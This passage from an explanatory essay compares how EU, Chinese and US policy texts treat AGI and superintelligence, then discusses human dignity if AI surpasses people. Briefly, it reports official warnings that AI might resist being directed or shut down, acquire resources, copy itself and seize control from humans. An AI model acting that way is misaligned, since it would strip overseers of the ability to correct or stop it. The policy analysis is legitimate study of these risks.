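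The European Union's AI Act is binding but doesn't use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". It covers "general-purpose" models, which show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Many existing models qualify, so the category is far broader than AGI. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control among those risks, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The EU is therefore preparing for one of the main dangers of superintelligence without relying on a forecast of when it will arrive.

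In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI like today's chatbots. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warns more explicitly that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, and it describes a future "intelligent society" in which people and machines work together. Together, these documents treat loss of control as a real risk, but their practical targets are more about spreading the use of AI than about building AI that surpasses people.

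| Text | AGI or superintelligence as a goal | As a risk | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's recommendation, 2024 | Yes | Mainly that China might get there first | Advice |
| White House accord, 2026 | Not in the reported terms | Yes, through controls and audits | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | No | Yes, through the incident channel | Talks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Loss of control, without either term | Binding law; voluntary code |
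| Politburo statement, 2023 | Yes, in one translation | Yes, in general terms | Political direction |
| Chinese safety framework, 2024 | No | Yes, including loss of control | Guidance |

### Human standing without superiority

These official texts are mostly about keeping control of AI. They give little guidance on how people should regard themselves if AI surpasses them. Religious leaders have discussed that question more directly. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note from two Vatican offices, argues that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, because it comes from being created in the image of God. On this view, a superintelligence could outperform everyone without reducing anyone's worth.

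The argument persuades only those who accept its religious premise, but there is a secular version. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and a newborn has done nothing to earn them. The declaration's next sentence supports this version less well because it describes humans as "endowed with reason and conscience", and if reason were the source of their rights, a better reasoner might claim more of them.

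Specialists still do most of the practical preparation for AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), for example, held an expert discussion of AGI as a global risk and planned a summit for that spring. Ministries could start by letting people appeal automated decisions to a human, which people would need even if AGI did not arrive until 2098.
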